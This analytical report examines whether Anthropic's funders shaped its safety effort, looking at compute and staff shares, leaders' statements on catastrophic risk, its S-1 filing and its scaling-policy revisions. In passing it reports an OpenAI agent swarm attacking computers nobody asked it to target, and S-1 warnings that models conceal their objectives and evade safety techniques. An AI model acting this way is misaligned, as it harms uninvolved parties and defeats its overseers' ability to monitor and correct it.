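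A single week's figure can't show a trend. Safety's share of computing could have fallen steadily from 30% in 2022, or doubled from 3% in 2025. One large training run can also distort a week's figure. If safety research uses 6 of 100 units of computing and a training run adds 50 units the following week, safety's share drops to 4%, although every safety experiment continues as before. If other research instead winds down by 40 units, the share rises to 10%.

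Customer demand can also distort safety's share of research computing. In late 2026, many customers wanted more capacity than Anthropic could supply. If the company met that demand by taking processors away from capability research, safety's percentage of the remaining research computing would rise. Anthropic would then look more committed to safety without running any more safety experiments. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the full allocation of computing, including the amount used to serve customers, perhaps every two weeks. A year of such reports would separate these effects and average out the fluctuations caused by training runs.

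### Whether 6% is small

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers rules that would require developers to reserve, for example, 70% of their computing for customers and 25% for safety research that outsiders can inspect. These are percentages of all computing, so the 25% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%. With 70% reserved for customers, safety research would take at least 25 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or more than four-fifths. Anthropic therefore falls much further short of this standard than a comparison of 6% with 25% implies. But the group designed the rules for a deliberate slowdown, in which capability research nearly stops, and no leading developer has ever claimed to work that way.

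A low share of computing can also coexist with a high share of researchers. IT之家 reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, but how much less is unclear. If the average safety researcher used as much computing as everyone else in research, safety's 6% share of computing would imply about 6% of the researchers. At a quarter as much, it would imply about 20%, and at a tenth as much, about 39%. These ratios are hypothetical, but none is absurd, so the computing figure is weak evidence of how many people work on safety.

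Safety's computing budget has very probably grown, whatever happened to its share, because Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown so fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that the company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If the July week's 6% share was typical, and research and development accounts for more than about a fifth of current spending, the computing for safety research now costs more than all of Anthropic's computing did in 2023.

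That growth is only partly reassuring to people worried about catastrophe. If more powerful models are more dangerous, safety research may need to grow as fast as capability research, so the share matters more than the amount. The amount matters more if safety research consists mainly of problems that only have to be solved once. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth, so a critic and a defender of Anthropic can interpret the same 6% differently.

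Anthropic produced the estimate itself, though it could easily have made the number more flattering by including the classifiers and the mixed work. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one, but the public may still see little of the evidence. When the evaluator METR studied how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, the company had the right to remove confidential information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to avoid helping competitors. An evaluator could confirm the 6% under similar terms, but readers would have to trust the evaluator, because a detailed log of computing jobs would also be valuable to competitors.

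### Safety work that also improves products

Work that serves both safety and product goals makes staff as hard to count as computing. Anthropic describes the alignment team's goal as ensuring that future models remain "helpful, honest, and harmless". Honesty and harmlessness matter for safety, but customers pay mostly for helpfulness. Training a model to follow instructions reliably serves both purposes, so an alignment researcher who spends a year on it might reasonably count as safety staff, product staff, or half of each.

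Funders could influence safety research without changing the number of safety staff. A company that wants to please commercial investors could keep all its safety researchers but move them from catastrophic risk to failures that customers notice, and the share of staff counted as working on safety would stay the same. That share can also fall because safety research succeeds. If a safety technique helps sell products, the company may move it, along with the people who developed it, to a product team.

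Counting only pure safety work avoids the first problem but makes the second worse, and counting all mixed work does the reverse. The best solution would be to publish both counts, so that readers could see the range, and to describe some of the projects. Dean and Larsen suggest describing perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects from each reporting period, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they use. They also warn that once people know the total is under scrutiny, a company may misclassify work without anyone intending to deceive.

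Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. One rule Gan tested is to commit to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work. This has little downside unless safety work also advances capability. If much of Anthropic's safety research is mixed in this way, a higher safety share may speed up the arrival of more powerful models as well as make them safer. Moskovitz, who wants the company to slow down, would presumably not see that as a clear improvement.

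### AI agents as researchers

Until about 2025, the number of safety researchers at a company was a rough guide to how much safety research it could do. That is becoming less true because AI agents now do much of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the company, found that by August agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. IT之家, citing the September release, reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. To get this figure, Anthropic listed about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and grouped them by type. Claude then investigated how employees did each type of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was.

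Safety research is part of this change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may someday have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, then tested how much of it a better method could close. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing.

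The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized production models, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Problems with a clear score also suit agents unusually well. Still, a project like this adds nothing to the safety headcount and very little to the computing total. The $18,000 it cost is trivial for Anthropic, and it paid for work that might otherwise have taken several researchers months.

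Automation makes safety's share of the staff a misleading measure of its share of the work only if AI agents help safety and capabilities researchers unequally. If agents made every researcher five times as productive, the two shares would still match. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, worry that automation may speed up capabilities more than safety, but treat this as an open question. They propose tracking how researchers divide their time and how much of a developer's research spending goes to capital, such as computing, instead of people.

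Two accounts of the September release conflict. According to IT之家, safety took about 12% of the computing within AI-driven research, twice its share of research computing as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports instead that AI-driven research made up about 12% of all research computing, in which case the figure has no bearing on safety. The first account is more likely to be right because it explains the method much more fully. If so, Anthropic's safety researchers were using agents more heavily than their colleagues, and a headcount would understate their share of the work.

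AI agents may also change both staffing ratios independently of investors. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring than before. If agents replace junior researchers faster than salespeople, research's share of the company will fall. If they replace junior engineers on capability projects first, safety's share of research will rise. An analyst who compared 2022 with 2026 and ignored automation could attribute either change to the new shareholders.

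The number of staff still matters because human attention now limits how much Anthropic can do with its agents. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, according to Wilmers and colleagues. People also still choose most of the problems to work on. A safety headcount in late 2026 therefore measures how much human judgement the company devotes to safety, but no longer how much safety research gets done.

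### The probable trend

The number of people working on safety at Anthropic has almost certainly risen since April 2022, when the whole company had no more than 40 people.

Safety's share of Anthropic's staff has probably fallen. Revelio's figures put the company at roughly 3,000 to 3,800 people in March 2026, depending on when the latest period of growth began. Even if Olson's plane carried 400 safety specialists and all of them worked at Anthropic, which is obviously too generous, they would have made up at most 13% of the company. For the share not to have fallen, no more than about five of the 40 employees in April 2022 could have been working mainly on safety. That seems too few for a company that had a safety team before it had a product, though it isn't impossible if most of the early staff were building models and infrastructure. The calculation also relies on a newspaper columnist's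 figure of speech, and a definition of safety broad enough to include several hundred more people would make it much weaker.

The size of the fall is unknown. It could have been from 60% to 5% or from 20% to 10%. Its timing is just as uncertain, so it can't be matched to the arrival of Amazon, the Gulf funds or any other investor.

Safety's shares of Anthropic's research staff and computing may each have risen or fallen. The share of research staff would be the best indicator of the company's priorities, and Anthropic could calculate it from payroll records by applying one definition of safety work to December of each year since 2021.

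## What Anthropic's leaders said about catastrophic risk as investors changed

Public statements by Anthropic's leaders have exact dates, so they can be matched against funding rounds, while counts of its safety staff are too sparse for that. This section compares the statements on four points: how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could happen, what governments should do, and what Anthropic itself will give up. Dario Amodei wrote or spoke most of the important statements, so the comparison mainly follows his public views.

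### Mild language in the altruist years

When Anthropic announced its Series A in May 2021, it presented itself as a research company that would make large AI models more reliable and easier to interpret and steer. It did not mention catastrophe. In March 2022 the Amodei siblings gave a long interview on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival. The host raised existential safety, but they mostly discussed research on current models, including flaws that might matter more in later ones.

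Anthropic's public language was therefore mildest when altruists supplied nearly all its money. This is the opposite of what we would expect if leaders spoke to please their funders, because Tallinn and Moskovitz are unlikely to have minded hearing more about extinction. But they could hear about it in private, and few people outside the field were listening before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

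In March 2023 Anthropic published a statement called "Core Views on AI Safety". By then, about 70% of its money had come from altruists and the rest from Google. Anthropic described three scenarios, in which making AI safe is fairly easy, very hard or practically impossible, and did not say which was most likely. If it was practically impossible, Anthropic promised to gather evidence that safety methods don't work and to warn the world, so that the development of dangerous AI could be prevented.

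Spark Capital led the Series C round that May. A week later Amodei signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic around this time and wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" among its staff (quoted by Willison). In the autumn, around the time of Amazon's first investment, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%.

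Anthropic's leaders voiced more alarm in public in the same year that altruists lost their dominance among its investors. The new investors probably didn't cause this, since ChatGPT had made AI a political subject and leaders of other developers also signed the extinction statement.

### Benefits in 2024, dangers again by 2026

Amodei's October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", was mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and democracy. Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion the following month, so the essay is the best candidate in the series for a change of tone that suited an investor. But Amodei also wrote in it that most people underestimated both the risks and the benefits. *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, by madplay, describes the 2024 essay as a portrait of a civilisation that has handled the risks well.

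In April 2025, Dario Amodei warned in "The Urgency of Interpretability" that very powerful AI might arrive before anyone understood how it worked. That September, about two weeks after the Series F round added Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as an investor, he told an audience at an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

Amodei's 25% in 2025 is the top of his 2023 range of 10% to 25%, but it may not reflect a change of mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes that range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's wording in 2023 was broader and covered people misusing AI or going to war over it. The phrases "catastrophically wrong" and "really, really badly" are too vague to show that he was more pessimistic in 2025 than in 2023.

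Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January 2026. In it he rejected "doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. He believed that doomerism had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that public debate had since swung too far towards opportunity. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings.

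Even so, Amodei called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian states would carry on. In June, the month Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft S-1, he published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In it, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

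### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei reversed his position on slowing down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

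Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, he said, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought there was plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two require rivals or governments to act.

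In November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human direction), and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts without argument that all will go well if everyone does their job.

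The table sets the answers beside whoever had supplied the largest share of Anthropic's money at the time.

| Text | Largest source of money | How likely? | How soon? | What should governments do? | What will Anthropic give up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A announcement, May 2021 | Altruists | No answer | No answer | No answer | Products, for the time being |
| "Core Views", March 2023 | Altruists | No figure, three scenarios | Huge effects perhaps within a decade | Respond if safety proves unworkable | In the worst case, it would help prevent dangerous AI |
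| Senate testimony, July 2023 | Altruists, just under half | "Substantial risk" of AI-aided biological attacks | 2 to 3 years | Secure the chip supply, require testing, fund measurement | Little alone; mainly rules for every developer |
| "Machines of Loving Grace", October 2024 | Strategic investors | No figure | Powerful AI as early as 2026 | Keep democracies ahead | Nothing specific |
| "The Urgency of Interpretability", April 2025 | Strategic investors | No figure | 2026 or 2027 | Light disclosure rules, chip export controls | More effort on interpretability |
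| Axios event, September 2025 | Financial and sovereign investors | 25% | Not part of the estimate | Not part of the estimate | Not part of the estimate |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", January 2026 | Financial and sovereign investors | No overall figure | Powerful AI perhaps in 1 to 2 years | Start with disclosure laws, keep export controls | Some running costs, for safety filters |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Financial and sovereign investors, listing in preparation | No figure | A dangerous swarm in 6 to 12 months | Require evaluators, support limits on speed | Some secrecy; speed only if others slow down |
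| S-1, October 2026 | Financial and sovereign investors, listing imminent | "Could" happen | Anthropic might notice an acceleration only afterwards | New rules could hurt the business | Some secrecy; speed only if others slow down |
| "Part 2", November 2026 | Financial and sovereign investors, then also public buyers | "Very small" with the right choices | The most dangerous stretch is now | Pass a five-part law | First voluntary steps under the same principles |

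Amodei's forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive hardly changed. In October 2024 he thought it might arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he still thought it "could be as little as 1–2 years away", so his earliest date had slipped by perhaps a year. His advice to governments changed most, from testing in 2023 to light disclosure rules in 2025 and speed limits in 2026. He gave the lightest advice when strategic investors predominated and the most demanding just before and after the listing. The most demanding advice also came after AI had started to do much of the research.

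The probabilities can't show a trend either. In November Amodei objected to the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of dice, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Someone could hold this view without contradiction and still put the overall chance at 25% if they doubted that developers and governments would choose well.

### Alarm without promises, and promises without alarm

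How alarming a statement sounds is a poor guide to what the speaker has promised. The extinction statement of May 2023 uses the most extreme language of all but commits its signatories to nothing. "Core Views", published almost twelve weeks earlier, is calm in tone but includes a promise that could one day require Anthropic to argue against its own business.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei expressed strong alarm but described a modest sacrifice. He wrote that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some models. That is a real expense that competitors can avoid, but he had ruled out slowing down.

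In September both alarm and commitment increased. Embedded evaluators leave Anthropic with less secrecy and less control over bad news, but their presence doesn't in itself delay a model. A slowdown would set the company back much more, and he offered that only as part of a coordinated strategy, which he said would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Between September and November the tone became calmer, with more about medicine and less about botnets, but Anthropic took on more voluntary steps. The essays can't establish whether those steps required any sacrifice, which depends on what the company did.

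Anthropic kept making one promise through every change of investors. In 2023 it said it would sound the alarm if safety proved unachievable, and in November 2026 Amodei wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But Anthropic itself decides whether that condition has been met. The promise is easy to keep repeating because nobody outside the company can show that it is time to act on it.

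### The S-1's sentence about humanity

Unlike an essay, the S-1 is subject to a US law that requires a company selling shares to disclose the main risks to its business, and buyers can sue if it misstates or omits something important. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary matters such as computing contracts, staff and regulation.

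In a sentence that made headlines, Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and operate them without enough safeguards and oversight. It said this applies particularly if the systems are misused, copied, turned into weapons or allowed a lot of autonomy. Nolan adds that the company acknowledged this concern exists even "within our organization".

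Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats keeping AI under control as a mostly routine problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. The phrase "within our organization" supports him, because Anthropic is reporting that some of its people are worried, which is much weaker than giving its own judgement. A reader could not tell from that wording that the chief executive had put the chance of a disaster as high as 25%.

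One fair reply is that lawyers must be able to defend every statement in a prospectus, and nobody can defend a particular probability of human extinction. The detailed warnings are also more alarming than the famous phrase. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave "may decline as a result". It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, also found a warning on page 186, outside the risk section, that misaligned AI could cause large-scale harm through actions its operators can't see or understand. The law on risk factors did not require Anthropic to repeat the point there.

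The reply works less well against another of Mowshowitz's complaints, that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Securities law doesn't stop a company from telling investors that it would hold back a profitable model, and investors have good reason to want to know if it would. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the returns on its safety spending were unclear, which at least tells shareholders that the spending may be unprofitable. But the article also describes Anthropic's emphasis on continually releasing models to stay competitive.

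The prospectus warning is weak evidence that Anthropic sincerely believes in the danger, and its cautious wording is also weak evidence that the company has softened its view. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk did the company no harm for five years and even helped its brand, whereas in a prospectus the company can be held liable for what it says. That is true, but the liability is mostly for omissions, since a shareholder who loses money can sue over a danger the company left out but would struggle to sue over one it exaggerated. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) also points out that the law requires the warning.

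### Whether Amodei believes it

If Amodei says what he believes, his views should change when the evidence about AI changes, and he should tell different audiences roughly the same thing. The September reversal fits the first expectation fairly well, because he attributed it to two recent developments that outsiders could confirm. He was also working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic had any investors.

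Several observers without an obvious stake believe Amodei. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that he is protecting a market position and describes him as someone near the frontier of AI who feels obliged to say what is coming. White reposted a less flattering argument that Anthropic "really believes" it is the only company sufficiently worried about superintelligence, and uses that belief to excuse one decision after another.

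Amodei's sincerity would not settle whether funders decide how much goes to safety. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that he hopes Anthropic's growing size will help him influence the industry. Someone with that view can honestly believe both that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic needs to keep raising money, as he argued to staff about the Gulf. His beliefs and his investors' interests would then rarely conflict in public.

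### Speech for recruits, regulators and customers

Amodei says that Anthropic's reputation for responsibility attracts staff. In the November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice soon afterward. He presents this as a way of improving the industry, and it may be one, but it also means that talking about safety helps Anthropic hire.

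Employees may also have influenced the timing of the September essay. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical draft of the coming risk factors, appeared two days before the essay. By then a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and publicly warned that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague had put the odds of human extinction above 10%. Staff concern gave the chief executive a reason to write something, whether or not he had changed his mind about AI.

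Critics focus more on regulators and competitors than on investors. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) says that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing and that slower frontier AI development "functions like a moat". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial races are dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race. Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

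The argument from self-interest is weak because it would apply whether Anthropic was ahead or slipping. A slowdown helps a leader keep its position and gives a company that is slipping time to catch up. Anthropic could have been either that September, since Karpf describes it as ahead and Mowshowitz describes it as having a poor quarter against OpenAI. Trent also notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all run competitors, agreed with the essay within hours. They would have been slow to endorse a plan that plainly favoured Anthropic, unless they expected nothing to come of it.

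Customers are the least likely main audience for Amodei's statements about risk. Between 2024 and 2026, those statements moved from everyday failures toward catastrophe. If he had been speaking mainly to the businesses that buy Claude, his focus should have moved in the opposite direction as sales grew.

### Softening for investors

Anthropic's leaders kept up their warnings before large funding rounds and even before the listing, which suggests they weren't softening their language to attract capital. Dario Amodei published his most alarming essay three months after the company submitted its draft S-1, when frightening investors could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars. At the listing, according to Nolan, Daniela Amodei stressed on stage at Nasdaq that a "safety-first" culture set Anthropic apart.

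The S-1 was more guarded than the essay published six weeks earlier, which is some evidence against the view that the warnings were meant to attract investors. On that view, a product that might take over the internet must be powerful, so alarm makes it more appealing. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the British politician Darren Jones, who noted that some people dismissed the fears as "marketing hype" before AI companies went public. If alarm were a way to attract investors, the S-1 should have been the most dramatic text, because they were certain to read it. However, lawyers might have toned down the S-1 whether the warnings were sincere or promotional.

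The contrast between these two texts is the best evidence for softening, because Anthropic had the same investors, technology and chief executive when both were written. In the September essay, Amodei wrote in the first person, gave a date and said that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". In the S-1, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement its core business plan and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. The S-1 is a legal document, which explains the missing date and the cautious wording, but not why recursive self-improvement is a grave danger in the essay and a commercial necessity in the S-1.

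Amodei could coherently answer that both descriptions are true, since Anthropic can't safely give up the activity alone, which is why he wants speed limits for everyone. Still, the essay's readers learned mainly about the danger, while the S-1's readers learned that Anthropic intends to go ahead. This looks more like a difference between audiences than a change over the years, which is what would coincide with the arrival of new investors.

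Overall, the leaders' statements fit sincere belief, adjusted for the audience, better than they fit the hypothesis that funders decide how much goes to safety. Leaders expressed more alarm in 2023 as the altruists' share fell, less in 2024 while strategic investors predominated, and more again before the listing. Only the 2024 dip is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and the evidence for it is mainly one essay.

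### How to check this comparison

The texts in the table are well known, so they may be unrepresentative. A reader could test the pattern by collecting every essay, testimony and long interview by either Amodei since 2021, removing dates and names, and having at least two people score the passages separately. They would score alarm from no mention of catastrophe to a specific and imminent one. They would score commitment from none, through demands on others and conditional promises, to sacrifices Anthropic makes on its own. They should also record the audience, and their scores should agree clearly more often than they would by chance. Scorers could still date some passages from their content, because they would know that a passage about the Hugging Face attack is from 2026.

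Scoring statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same way would show how much of each change followed a wider trend. If leaders at all three companies expressed less alarm in 2024, Amazon's money is a poor explanation for Amodei's essay. The case that investment softened Anthropic's statements would be much stronger than it is now if only Anthropic's leaders expressed less alarm that year, and did so again in the months before other large funding rounds.

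The S-1 allows a more direct check. US rules require a company to publish its confidential drafts before it starts marketing the shares, so anyone can compare the June and October wording on existential risk to see whether Anthropic strengthened or weakened it after Amodei's essay. The regulator's letters to the company about those drafts normally become public at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so in mid-December 2026 or later. They could show whether Anthropic chose its cautious phrasing or changed it at the regulator's request.

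## Decisions that set safety commitments against money, and what insiders say about them

Decisions that lose or risk money are better evidence of how much Anthropic's leaders value safety than a chief executive's warnings, because publishing a warning loses little money. The table lists six decisions in which keeping a safety commitment meant losing or risking money. The last column gives a judgement of which account best fits each decision, and several of these judgements are close.

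| Decision | What it cost or saved | What investors wanted | What investors did | Best-fitting account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening the tests in the Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Saved staff time and lowered the risk of delay | Not known | Nothing known | Experience with the tests, by Anthropic's account |
| Dropping the promise to pause, February 2026 | Saved the cost of a possible future pause | Not known | Nothing known | Competition |
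| Refusing the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | A $200 million contract, and a risk to much larger sales | A settlement, though they disagreed about the terms | Pressed Amodei and contacted officials | Founders' convictions, backed by employees |
| Restricting access to Claude Mythos, 2026 | Lost sales of unknown size | Not known | Nothing known | Founders' convictions or customer demand |
| Pausing some training after security incidents, 2026 | Lost time, amount unknown | Not known | Nothing known | Employees' wishes, and the incidents themselves |
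| Offering to slow down if rivals do, September 2026 | Nothing so far | Moskovitz wanted a slowdown; others not known | Moskovitz spoke publicly | Competition |

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its software. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, would need stronger protection than a harmless one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

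Employees seem to have described Anthropic's policy in firmer terms than its original wording. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about who could still stop Anthropic from building its next model, quotes the company's statement that its system of levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training. Another clause let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

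Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but changed how Anthropic would decide what was adequate. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also dropped a numerical safety margin and allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three. Anthropic said the three-month cycle had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody yet knew enough to set a precise margin.

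SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week, and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic may have been right that the old tests were poor, but outsiders can check whether a company ran a test it had promised to run more easily than they can judge its argument.

In May 2025, Anthropic made a smaller change that more directly affected a commitment about to become costly. It narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic put that level into effect for the first time the same month. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of theft.

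Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced much of the policy.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, by implication | Don't train or deploy | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| How Anthropic judges the danger | Tests fixed in advance | An argument that the model is well short of a threshold | A published report on overall risk every three to six months |
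| Safeguards for much more capable models | Largely undefined | Largely undefined | Non-binding company goals, and recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies when a competitor with weak safety measures is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

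The main argument for the change is that one developer's pause may not make the world safer. If careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, cited by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

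Critics answer that a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. GovAI was more sympathetic. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, it accepted that the competitive problem was real and found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, but warned that companies that had copied the policy might copy the retreat too.

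The escape clause in the first version makes it hard to say that Anthropic broke the letter of its promise. But by the company's own account, no competitor had yet forced the choice. Anthropic withdrew the commitment before keeping it required a sacrifice, so the promise's power to restrain the company was never tested.

### What the timing of the policy changes can show

Anthropic's $30 billion Series G round closed in the same month as version 3.0 of the policy was released. Investors had an interest in the change. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a PitchBook estimate that Anthropic's valuation made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, and a long pause would put that revenue at risk. The essay also notes that each time Anthropic loosened the policy, its valuation was higher than the time before.

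Timing alone is weak evidence that investors changed the policy, however. Anthropic's valuation rose at every funding round, so nearly anything it did later, good or bad, happened at a higher valuation. The first version of the policy, with its implied promise to pause, appeared in the same month as Amazon's first investment, when altruists' share of the money had already dropped to a quarter at most. If timing showed that Series G caused version 3.0, it would also show that Amazon's investment caused version 1.0. Nobody has suggested that the Pentagon wrote version 3.0, although it took effect on the day the US defence secretary met Amodei to demand looser terms for military use.

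A record of the decision would be better evidence. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure in February, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital had a vote, and the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board. No one's vote is public. Semafor mentions a board member who defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but it doesn't report any board member mentioning investors.

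Competition fits the decision best as an explanation, because Anthropic gave it as the reason and the two remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do. But a company that wanted to please investors could give the same reason. Money could have influenced the decision without any request from investors, if leaders expected future shareholders to dislike a binding promise to stop.

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times in the five months after February, reaching version 3.4 in July. An April revision let the trust demand outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gave more authority to the people with the least stake in the share price, although they still can't order a pause.

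### The Pentagon's demand

The Defense Department wanted four leading developers to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on a later court opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

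The Pentagon had offered compromise wording. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the text contained "legalese" that would let officials disregard the limits at will. Within a day or so of the refusal, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive said the agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

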